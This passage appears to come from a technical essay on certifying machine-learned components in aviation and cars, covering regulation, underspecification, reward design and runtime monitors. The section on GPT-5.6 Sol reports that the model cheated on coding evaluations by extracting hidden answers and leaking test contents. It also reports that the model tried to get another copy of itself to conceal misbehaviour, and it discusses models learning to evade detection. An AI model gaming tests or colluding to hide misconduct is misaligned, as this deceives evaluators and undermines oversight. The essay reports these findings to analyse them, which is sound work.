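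### EASA's learning assurance and the W-shaped process

European regulators have built their approach around the data and the training. In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA argued that assurance should shift to the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data, and to the learning process and its verification. EASA called this *learning assurance*. The definition reproduced by Bezzecchi and colleagues closely follows development assurance. Developers take planned and systematic steps to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component satisfies its requirements and also performs well on new inputs.

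The W-shaped process puts these steps in order. Between the component's requirements and its installation, it inserts a second V for data and training:

1. Engineers write the requirements on the learned component and define its operational design domain.
2. They specify, collect and label the data, then check the data against the requirements on them.
3. They train the model and verify it. This is the middle peak of the W.
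4. They convert the trained model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, and verify the converted model.
5. They verify the component against the requirements from step 1, then continue up the ordinary V to the system and the aircraft.

Step 4 is necessary because the aircraft's computer may store numbers less precisely than the computers used for training. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the aircraft's computer stores each as one of 256 evenly spaced values, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.004. That could change the advice when two scores are nearly equal. EASA therefore wants developers to document the conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

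EASA also asks for a quantified bound on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs. For a test set of $n$ independent images that the developers did not use for training or selection, statistics supplies a simple one. With 95% confidence,

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{measured error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 images, the margin is about 0.0055, so if the measured error rate is 1%, the true rate could be as high as 1.55%. Reducing the margin to 0.0001 would take about 150 million images. The formula assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see in service, so whether the margin is valid depends on how people collected the data.

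This process uses more than one of the three views. Step 2 sets requirements for the data, while step 5 evaluates the component against a requirement that predates the data. Keeping both is sensible, because a team that stopped after step 3 would know only that its network agreed with its data.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. The second proposal had not appeared by early September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* noted that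 comments on the first had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, but not fully automated operation.

### The joint standard and its ceiling at Level C

There is still no agreed method for meeting EASA's objectives. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, has been working on one since 2019, called ED-324/ARP6983. According to the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze.

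The draft treats the model and the data processing needed to run it as one unit, the *machine learning constituent*. System-level safety assessment continues largely as before, DO-178C still applies to the software that implements the model, and the new standard covers what falls between them. The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is too simple if the threshold is an average. Of the two pedestrian detectors compared earlier, the one with better recall missed ten times as many people in the car's path.

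Developers may use the first issue of the standard only when the functional hazard assessment calls for assurance level C or D. This excludes a collision adviser whose wrong instruction would be catastrophic, including a network like those of ACAS Xu if its output were final. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not accept learned components at those levels at first. EASA also will not let developers claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

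The committee has not published the standard. EUROCAE once gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aiming for June 2026. In its June 2026 annual report, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the document as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

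The same page lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, due later, in June 2027. A policy trained on rewards has no labelled examples to check. The reward takes the place of the labels and the simulator takes the place of the images, so a requirement such as "two annotators must agree" has no obvious equivalent. An engineer could review the reward, but a small change in it can alter the policy's behaviour, as with the alert penalties in ACAS Xu.

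### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA objects that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the model that will actually fly. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, who also list six characteristics that the FAA has described to industry. Applicants would write requirements based on these characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets them. For a network that recommends cruising altitudes, the requirements might look like this:

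| Characteristic | What it concerns | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Within 300 feet of the expected altitude on every example |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Recommend an altitude the aircraft can reach; outside the domain, show nothing |
| Expected error | Statistical size of the error in use | Average error below 200 feet |
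| Level of confidence | How sure the developers are of that figure | 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the recommendation by no more than 200 feet |
| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs | Examples throughout the permitted range of weight, wind and temperature |

Most of these requirements would make sense for a conventional program, and an assessor could check them without knowing how the developers trained the network. Precision and data completeness are exceptions. The FAA measures precision against the outputs specified in the modelling data, and wants the data to cover the valid inputs in order to "define the intended behavior". So although the FAA wants to judge the finished product, it relies on the data to define what the product should do. This is harmless for the altitude network, because the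 original algorithm can supply the right outputs. But if a pedestrian detector's data labelled a crouching worker as a cone, "cone" would count as the expected output.

### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

The FAA's argument is strong because a careful process can still produce a network that fails in low sun, and passengers depend on the network rather than on the records of how it was developed. As noted earlier, a rigorous process is less effective at removing errors from trained weights than from ordinary code. Engineers can also easily run a frozen network millions of times.

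But some faults are invisible in the product. Suppose developers randomly split the frames of a video into a training set and a test set. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so many test images have a close copy in the training set. If half of the test images have such copies and the network gets all of those right, along with 95% of the rest, it scores 97.5%. Its error rate on new scenes is 5%, twice the 2.5% measured in the test. An assessor cannot discover this from the weights or the score, only from records of where each image came from. EASA requires this kind of traceability.

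How much product evidence can achieve also depends on the level. By the 95% rule for failure-free testing, and using the probabilities that accompany each level, developers would need the following test time:

| Level | Failure probability per hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

At Level C, 100 copies running in realistic simulators could finish the testing in about four months, and at Level D one copy could finish in the same time. The FAA's preference is therefore practical for the functions that the first issue of the joint standard will allow, and measured performance should be the main evidence for them. Process evidence is still needed to show that the measurement is sound, especially that the test data are independent, representative and correctly labelled. The two authorities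 are closer than the FAA's complaint implies, since EASA also requires performance tests on independent data.

Product evidence is not enough at Levels A and B, as it was not for conventional software, but learning assurance has no long safety record to compensate. Approving a few networks at Levels C and D will build that record only slowly, so allowing approval no higher than Level C is reasonable for now.

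## Models that meet the same requirements and behave differently

A safety requirement that leaves the design open lets developers use any design that meets it. This is fairly safe when people write the software, because they know things that the requirement does not mention. For example, the incubator's first two rules allow the heater to switch on and off every second, but few programmers would have written it that way, because they know that constant switching wears out a heater. When a controller is learned instead, training fills such gaps with whatever behaviour fits the data.

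Large language models are a partial exception. They have learned from so much human writing that they often fill gaps in their instructions as a person would, and application developers rely on this when they write those instructions, called the prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested three models on 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases where the prompt left out a requirement, the models still met it at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about bad weather, the figure was 22.9%. When a new version of a model came out, compliance was also about twice as likely to drop sharply for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Newer models may fill more gaps than these did, but safety requirements often concern unusual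 situations, where the models did worst.

### Equal scores on the test, different behaviour elsewhere

The standard account of this problem comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs and right answers from which the developers draw both their training data and their test data. The risk of a model $f$ is its average loss on that distribution:

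$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

The test set gives an estimate of this number. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every model the developers could end up with, and let $\varepsilon$ be a difference too small to matter. The models that do about as well as the best one form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \right\}$$

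Training is *underspecified* if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. This becomes dangerous if the inputs in service follow a shifted distribution $P'$ and two members $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ there:

$$R_P(f_1) \approx R_P(f_2) \quad\text{but}\quad R_{P'}(f_1) \ll R_{P'}(f_2)$$

The test cannot distinguish the two models, so chance decides which one the developers install.

Even a model with two adjustable numbers can fit the same data in different ways and give different predictions. D'Amour and colleagues use a textbook model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. The values $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ give growth of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta = 0.7$ and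 $D = 2$, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%.

To look for the same effect in neural networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary images from the ImageNet collection, on damaged versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings:

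| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.11 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The spread in accuracy between networks is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network two standard deviations above the average would recognise about 24.5% of the pixelated images, compared with about 14.9% for a network two standard deviations below it. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably indicate which networks would be more accurate on damaged ones. Even on ordinary images, two networks with almost the same accuracy gave different answers 16% of the time on average.

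The researchers found the same pattern in a larger classifier that had first learned from a much bigger collection of images. Its 30 copies averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, and 46.2% on images with changed contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. More data and a bigger network had raised the accuracy without removing the underspecification. An engineer therefore has less reason to dismiss the differences among the first 50 networks on the grounds that all of them are useless on pixelated images.

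### What later work has found

Speech recognition gives a recent and more extreme example. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted one speech model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the share of words the six versions got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points. A developer who chose the version that did best on the first test would have chosen the one that did worst on Common Voice.

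All six versions started from identical weights, so the seed could affect them mainly through the order of the training examples and through dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Most of the spread remained when dropout was turned off. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the spread on most measures, but training for longer on the same recordings did not.

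These results also show that a confidence interval from testing one version of a model does not capture how much versions can differ. For the group of speakers with the highest error rate, testing one version gave an interval 1.76 points wide, but the six versions spanned 4.68 points. The interval accounts for random variation in which recordings were tested, but not in training. The error bound in EASA's learning assurance has the same limit, since it applies to the network that the developers tested and not to the next one they train. Underspecification therefore strengthens the FAA's case for examining the model that will fly.

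Others have found the effect in different tasks. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry that its developers trained 12 times. Two runs had identical error scores but disagreed on 17 of 1,000 test items. For 6.2% of items, some of the 12 runs were right and others were wrong. The paper attributes this to the seed alone, which slightly overstates the seed's role because the runs also used four different amounts of training data. For medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds means developers need more evidence to claim that one model beats another.

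### Shortcuts that the test does not penalise

Models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ can differ because some use a *shortcut*, a pattern that gives correct answers in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues measured one in a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, using records of more than 700,000 people.

Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine levels in the blood. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning as part of a routine set of tests. When staff are worried about a patient, they may take extra samples at other hours and run a smaller set of tests. A model could therefore predict kidney injury partly from the time and type of test, which reflect how worried the doctors are. It would then do worse in a hospital with a different routine.

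The researchers trained 15 versions, one for each combination of five seeds and three types of network. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well they identified the patients who later developed the injury. When the researchers shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread out. Of two versions that differed only in their seed, one changed its predictions far more than the other, and the two mostly flipped different decisions. Some of the fall may be legitimate, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain real medical information, but that would not explain why two versions with nearly equal scores reacted so differently.

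Underspecification differs from a shortcut that raises the test score, as with the crouching workers labelled as traffic cones. D'Amour and colleagues cite a similar case, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. In such cases, developers must accept a lower test score to get the model they want. When training is merely underspecified, a model without the shortcut may score just as well, and developers only need a way to find it.

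### Rewards as requirements

The reward in reinforcement learning looks much like a statement of what the controller must do. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, presented their controller as a shift "towards what should be achieved, rather than how". A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel for nuclear fusion research in which magnetic coils hold plasma, a very hot gas, in place. Engineers normally design several controllers for it that must not interfere with one another, and redo much of the work for each new plasma shape. The researchers replaced these controllers with a single neural network that commands 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

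The researchers trained the network in a simulator. At every step, the reward function scored each objective, such as the plasma's current or the position of its edge, from 0 to 1 by how close it was to its target, then combined the scores into one number. If the plasma crossed a forbidden limit, the simulation stopped with a large penalty. The researchers then froze the weights and ran the network on a real tokamak in Switzerland. In the first demonstration, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, against an aim of 2 cm.

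Degrave and colleagues write that a good reward should be "minimally specified", to leave the learning procedure as much freedom as possible. When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, the controller produced a less elongated plasma, which had the benefit of avoiding a vertical instability even though the reward didn't require it. But elongated plasmas hold their heat better, so the same behavior would have been a problem for an experimenter who wanted an elongated plasma and forgot to specify it.

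Another gap was harmful because the coils' power supplies sometimes stuck at zero when the current changed direction. The researchers added a penalty for currents near zero, and the controller learned to raise the voltage as it reversed the current, which stopped the sticking. This penalty concerns the coils rather than the plasma, so the reward now specified part of how the controller should do its task.

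In research on self-driving cars, rewards often contain much more of the "how". In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and judged that 13 rewarded ways of driving as well as outcomes. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The researchers endorse the textbook advice to reward only outcomes.

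A reward for outcomes can still favour a policy that breaks the intended requirement. Suppose a car must hit no more than one person in a million trips, and its designers choose the reward

$$\text{score} = -(\text{seconds taken}) - 1000 \times (\text{people hit})$$

The simulator stops any trip after 600 seconds. Training could find three policies:

| Policy | Time | People hit per trip | Expected score |
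|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down beside parked vans | 120 s | 1 in 1,000,000 | −120.001 |
| Keep up speed beside parked vans | 100 s | 1 in 10,000 | −100.1 |
| Never set off | 600 s | 0 | −600 |

The policy that keeps up its speed scores highest, although it hits 100 times as many people as the requirement allows. It saves 20 seconds on every trip, and the added danger lowers its score by only about 0.1 points. The designers must raise the penalty from 1,000 to more than about 202,000 for slowing down to score highest. If they raise it above 480 million, never driving scores highest.

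The designers can find this range only if they know how fast and how dangerous the available policies are, which depends on the design. Unlike a requirement, which sets a limit, a reward sets a trade-off, here between seconds and lives. Knox and colleagues worked out the trade-offs implied by nine published rewards. None required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and even the strictest would allow 2,000 times as many crashes as such a driver has.

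Designers should therefore treat a reward as part of the design, like the choice of training images. The requirement "no more than one person in a million trips" still applies to the finished policy, whatever reward produced it, and testers can check that requirement separately.

### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can have the same weakness as a reward, as a recent measurement of a language model illustrates. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced as the company's new flagship. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a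 few minutes and a day.

The model often passed by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed what the hidden tests contained. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

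| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given; outside the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Each treatment corresponds to a different requirement. A model that steals the answers can meet the requirement "produce work that passes the hidden tests" but not "solve the task by permitted means". The stricter requirement restricts the means, but it still concerns actions an observer can see, so testers can enforce it without looking inside the model.

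The measurement shows how far a score can diverge from the ability the testers meant to measure, but not why the model cheats. METR tested the finished model, not its training, and believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often cheating occurs.

### Four ways to close the gaps

Engineers have proposed several remedies for underspecification. Applied to the kidney model, they might add these requirements:

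| Remedy | Illustrative requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Add requirements as gaps appear | Predict equally well in hospitals that take blood samples in the evening | Behaviour |
| Constrain the class of models | Do not use the time of day as an input | Inputs and structure |
| Test the mechanism | No internal calculation may depend on how many tests the doctors ordered | Internals |
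| Require explanations | State which measurements raised the predicted risk, and why | Reasons |

Only the added requirements are limited to what the model must do, while the other remedies also partly specify how it does it. The environment can justify such a restriction, so it need not be implementation bias. For example, hospitals differ in when they take blood.

**Adding requirements** is the most familiar remedy, and Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) have turned it into a procedure in *From Failure to Alignment*. They describe the operating conditions with a formal grammar, generate scenarios from it automatically, and run them in a driving simulator. Their automatic braking system failed in some scenarios with children, with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. For each failure, engineers decide whether to improve the system, refine the requirement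 or narrow the stated operating conditions, and then search for failures again.

This works for gaps that someone finds, as the stuck coils in the tokamak also show. There is no evidence that the search ever finishes, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it does. The search covers only conditions that the grammar can express. D'Amour and colleagues also found that a model's results on one special test were often a poor predictor of its results on another, so each gap may need its own test.

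Longer lists of requirements can cause problems too. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, the language models' performance on them fell by up to 19%. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) added thresholds, fixed before deployment, at which a software agent must reconsider or hand over to a person. Applying these thresholds to recorded runs of seven language models meaningfully improved the refusal rate on harmful tasks for only two, both of which already refused most such tasks.

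**Constraining the class of models** has some direct support. D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of the kidney model without the time stamps, and it did just as well on the ordinary test. As the definition predicts, a constraint that removes only some members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ does not lower the test score. But the researchers call the result preliminary, and an equal score on the ordinary test does not show that the model would do better in another hospital. Removing the time stamps may not remove the shortcut either, because a routine set of blood tests also suggests that it is morning. Developers also have to know about a shortcut before they can exclude it.

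Engineers can sometimes turn such a constraint back into a requirement on behaviour. For example, they can require that the predicted risk stay the same when every recorded time moves by six hours, instead of forbidding the clock as an input. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests *contrastive evaluations*. The requirement does not restrict the design, and a tester needs only pairs of inputs to check it. A requirement on behaviour is usually the better choice where one is possible, although it too covers only the changes somebody thinks of.

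**Testing the mechanism** means examining the numbers inside the network. One method is to switch off the parts that seem to perform a function and compare the effect with that of switching off similar parts chosen at random. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) did this in several language models, then repeated the random comparison with eight more seeds. In one model, the random comparison first gave a figure of 36%, but the new seeds averaged 8%. In another, the seed hardly mattered. An assessor who saw only one random comparison could therefore misjudge how much the suspected parts contribute.

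Another method uses a probe, a small model trained to read some property from a network's internal numbers. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate how far to trust a language model's answers. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance, one probe's score fell from 0.61 on familiar data to −0.33 on a different task. A probe is also learned and, like the network, can fail when the data distribution shifts. These methods are useful for finding suspicious behaviour, but neither result supports using them to prove that a network works in the required way.

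**Requiring explanations** is the safety requirement with the weakest evidence. D'Amour and colleagues name explanations as a promising way to express what a model should rely on, but an explanation is itself a model output and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. This can be partially tested in language models, because many write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. METR had access to this text for GPT-5.6 Sol and observed the model reasoning about the test environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had not trained the model against its written reasoning, since doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions.

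OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that a future model that showed far fewer such faults might have learned to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. According to METR, ordinary testing before release could not settle which had happened, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

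## Giving the safety requirement to a monitor around the learned controller

The remedies for underspecification are all meant to improve the learned controller. Engineers can instead assume that the controller will sometimes output dangerous commands, and surround it with conventional parts that block them. This approach is called *runtime assurance* because the checks run while the system is operating.

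As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain, the surrounding parts leave the controller alone unless safety requires them to step in. In the simplest version, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the present speed.
2. A *runtime monitor*, a separate part built by conventional methods, predicts where that action would lead.
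3. If a simpler backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If not, a switch hands control to the backup, which might brake as hard as it can.
5. Once the danger has passed, the switch may return control to the learned controller.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this arrangement to the *Simplex architecture*, a design that Seto and others named in 1998. Lui Sha, who applied it to aircraft in 2001, summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the design was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers safely and update them while a system was running. The controller does not have to be a learned one. The Boeing 777, an example given in *Certified Control* (2021), runs a complex flight controller alongside a second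 one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

### When the monitor must switch

A monitor must intervene before a limit is broken, while it can still prevent the violation. Hobbs and colleagues describe two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. If they are 31 metres apart and closing fast, they still meet the requirement, but no manoeuvre can stop them from breaking it a moment later.

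The monitor therefore needs two sets of states. Let $X_{\text{ok}}$ contain every state that meets the requirement now. Let $X_{\text{rec}}$ contain the states from which the backup can go on meeting it:

$$X_{\text{rec}} = \{x : \phi_b(t; x) \in X_{\text{ok}} \ \text{for all } t \ge 0\}$$

Here $\phi_b(t;x)$ is the state after $t$ seconds if the system starts at $x$ with the backup in control. Let $\tau$ be the reaction time, the longest delay before the backup could take effect, and let $\text{Reach}_\tau(x,u)$ be every state the system might pass through in that time under the proposed action $u$. The monitor lets the action through only if

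$$\text{Reach}_\tau(x, u) \subseteq X_{\text{rec}}$$

The earlier car, which travels at 13.9 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s², shows how this works. Suppose that an obstacle stands 22 metres ahead and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds:

| Proposed action | Speed after 0.5 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 13.9 m/s | 15.1 m | 13.8 m | Allowed |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 14.9 m/s | 14.8 m | 15.9 m | Blocked |

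A Simplex switch would respond to the second proposal with full braking. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that choose the safe action closest to the proposed one. In this case, a filter could allow an acceleration of just under 1.1 m/s². Filtering gives passengers a smoother ride, but it takes more computing power and is harder to design.

Engineers can calculate $X_{\text{rec}}$ in advance, but this becomes impractical for complicated systems. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre before each decision. The simulated manoeuvre must end in a state known to stay safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. A longer simulation lets the monitor allow more actions, but its prediction becomes less accurate.

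### What the aviation standard requires

The standards organisation ASTM sets out this arrangement for aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard covers any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted development assurance, such as a neural network or commercial software whose source code is unavailable. The committee wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but expects some of it to suit crewed ones. The first edition appeared in 2017, and ASTM lists the second as active.

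The standard gives each part its own requirements:

| Part | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check incoming data for impossible values and inconsistencies before other parts use them |
| Safety monitor | Detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of a safe state, and select a recovery function |
| Switch | Pass on exactly one source of commands at all times |
| Recovery function | Have a command ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within set bounds |

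Designers must also work out where the protection applies. If $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of operating points at which recovery function $i$ is known to work, and $D_{M_j}$ is the same for monitor $j$, the protected region is

$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

The aircraft may use the arrangement only inside this region. The formula is slightly too permissive, because it counts a point as protected if any monitor and any recovery function work there, even if they address different dangers. For example, a monitor that detects other aircraft doesn't help if the only recovery function available is a climb away from the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition better when they require that, at every point, a monitor be able to trigger a *suitable* recovery function.

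### Where the safety requirement goes

Conventional parts now have to meet the unchanged requirement to keep two aircraft 30 metres apart, or a car clear of obstacles. A programmer can write the monitor's rule from a specification, a reviewer can read it, and both can trace it to the hazard analysis. The learned controller only has to meet a performance requirement, such as reaching the destination on time without triggering the monitor too often. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the mechanism does not depend on how the main controller works internally, so engineers need not verify the mechanism again whenever that controller changes.

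Using a monitor also deals with part of the traceability problem. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may contain unintended functions, but argues that the surrounding architecture prevents them from affecting safety. Nobody then has to find every one of them in the weights. But the argument covers only behaviour that would break a monitored limit. If nobody has written a limit on how close the car may pass a cyclist, the monitor will not enforce one, so the hazard analysis still has to be complete.

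The separation between requirement and design now lies between $X_{\text{ok}}$, which comes from the world and would be the same for any design, and $X_{\text{rec}}$, which depends on the backup. If the manufacturer fits weaker brakes that decelerate at 5 m/s², the car needs 19.3 metres instead of 13.8 to stop from 13.9 m/s, and the monitor must switch earlier. The switching rule is therefore a derived requirement, but engineers can calculate it and write it down, unlike the choices that result from training.

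A monitor also needs a limit on false alarms, because one that never let the car move would satisfy every safety rule. If a monitor checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm in one check out of a million, it will take control unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the backup does, since sudden full braking on a motorway is itself a hazard.

### Sharing an assurance level between independent parts

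Car and aircraft standards let engineers divide a demanding assurance level between independent parts that would all have to fail to cause harm. Under ISO 26262, engineers can meet an ASIL D requirement with one part at ASIL C and another at ASIL A, two parts at ASIL B, or one part at ASIL D and another developed under ordinary quality management. If A to D count as 1 to 4 and quality management counts as 0, the two parts always add up to the original level.

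ARP4754B has a similar rule. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independently developed parts, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to at least level B. These combinations are conventions, like the levels themselves.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that F3269 requires the conventional components (the monitor, switch and recovery function) to meet the assurance level that the learned function would have needed. If that was level A, all three must reach it. The learned controller itself may have no assurance level, which is more permissive than ARP4754B. Developers who have done some assurance work on it may still be able to claim partial credit.

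The rule in ARP4754B is compatible with the draft standard for machine learning, whose first issue goes no higher than level C. In principle, a learned controller at level C and a conventional monitor and backup at level A could together perform a level A function. An aviation authority would still have to accept that the controller is independent of the monitor and backup.

### How much protection depends on independence

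Suppose a learned controller proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000. If the misses are independent of whatever caused the proposals, the rate at which dangerous actions get through is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

That meets the objective for a hazardous failure condition, assuming the backup always works. But some causes may affect both parts. Low sun could hide an obstacle from the controller's camera and from the monitor's. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous proposals, $m$ the monitor's ordinary miss rate, and $\beta$ the share of dangerous proposals whose cause also blinds the monitor. The rate becomes

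$$\lambda\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m]$$

| Share with a common cause ($\beta$) | Dangerous actions per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | about 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 10⁻³ |

If a common cause is behind just 1% of the proposals, the protection is 100 times weaker and meets only the objective for a major failure condition. Reducing the monitor's ordinary miss rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million would barely help, because the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Engineers would do better to give the monitor a different kind of sensor, for the same reason that the incubator's monitor needed its own power supply.

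The common share is also hard to measure. By the 95% rule, the monitor would have to catch 30,000 dangerous proposals without a miss to show that no more than one in 10,000 gets past it. In service, the controller makes one such proposal per 1,000 hours, so this would take 30 million hours, as long as demonstrating 10⁻⁷ per hour directly. A simulator can feed the monitor 30,000 dangerous proposals in a day. This tests the monitor's logic well, but it reveals common causes only if somebody has built them into the simulation.

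By the same formula, engineers can change the learned controller without verifying the arrangement again if the monitor catches every dangerous proposal, because then $\lambda$ does not matter. But if the monitor misses one in 10,000, and retraining increases dangerous proposals from one in 1,000 hours to one in 100, the total rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The learned controller therefore needs its own safety requirement, a maximum rate of dangerous proposals. This requirement is practical to test, because demonstrating a rate below 10⁻³ per hour takes only about 3,000 hours. ASTM likewise advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design.

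### What flight experience and case studies show

The best-documented flown example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which protects aircraft flown by human pilots rather than by a learned controller. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path, with a safety margin, would meet the terrain. It always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

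In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system's designers ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". One pilot had said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and it could then prevent no collisions. To find out what counts as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. They also left deliberate gaps in the protected region by keeping the system inactive during landing, during aerial refuelling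 and at very low speed.

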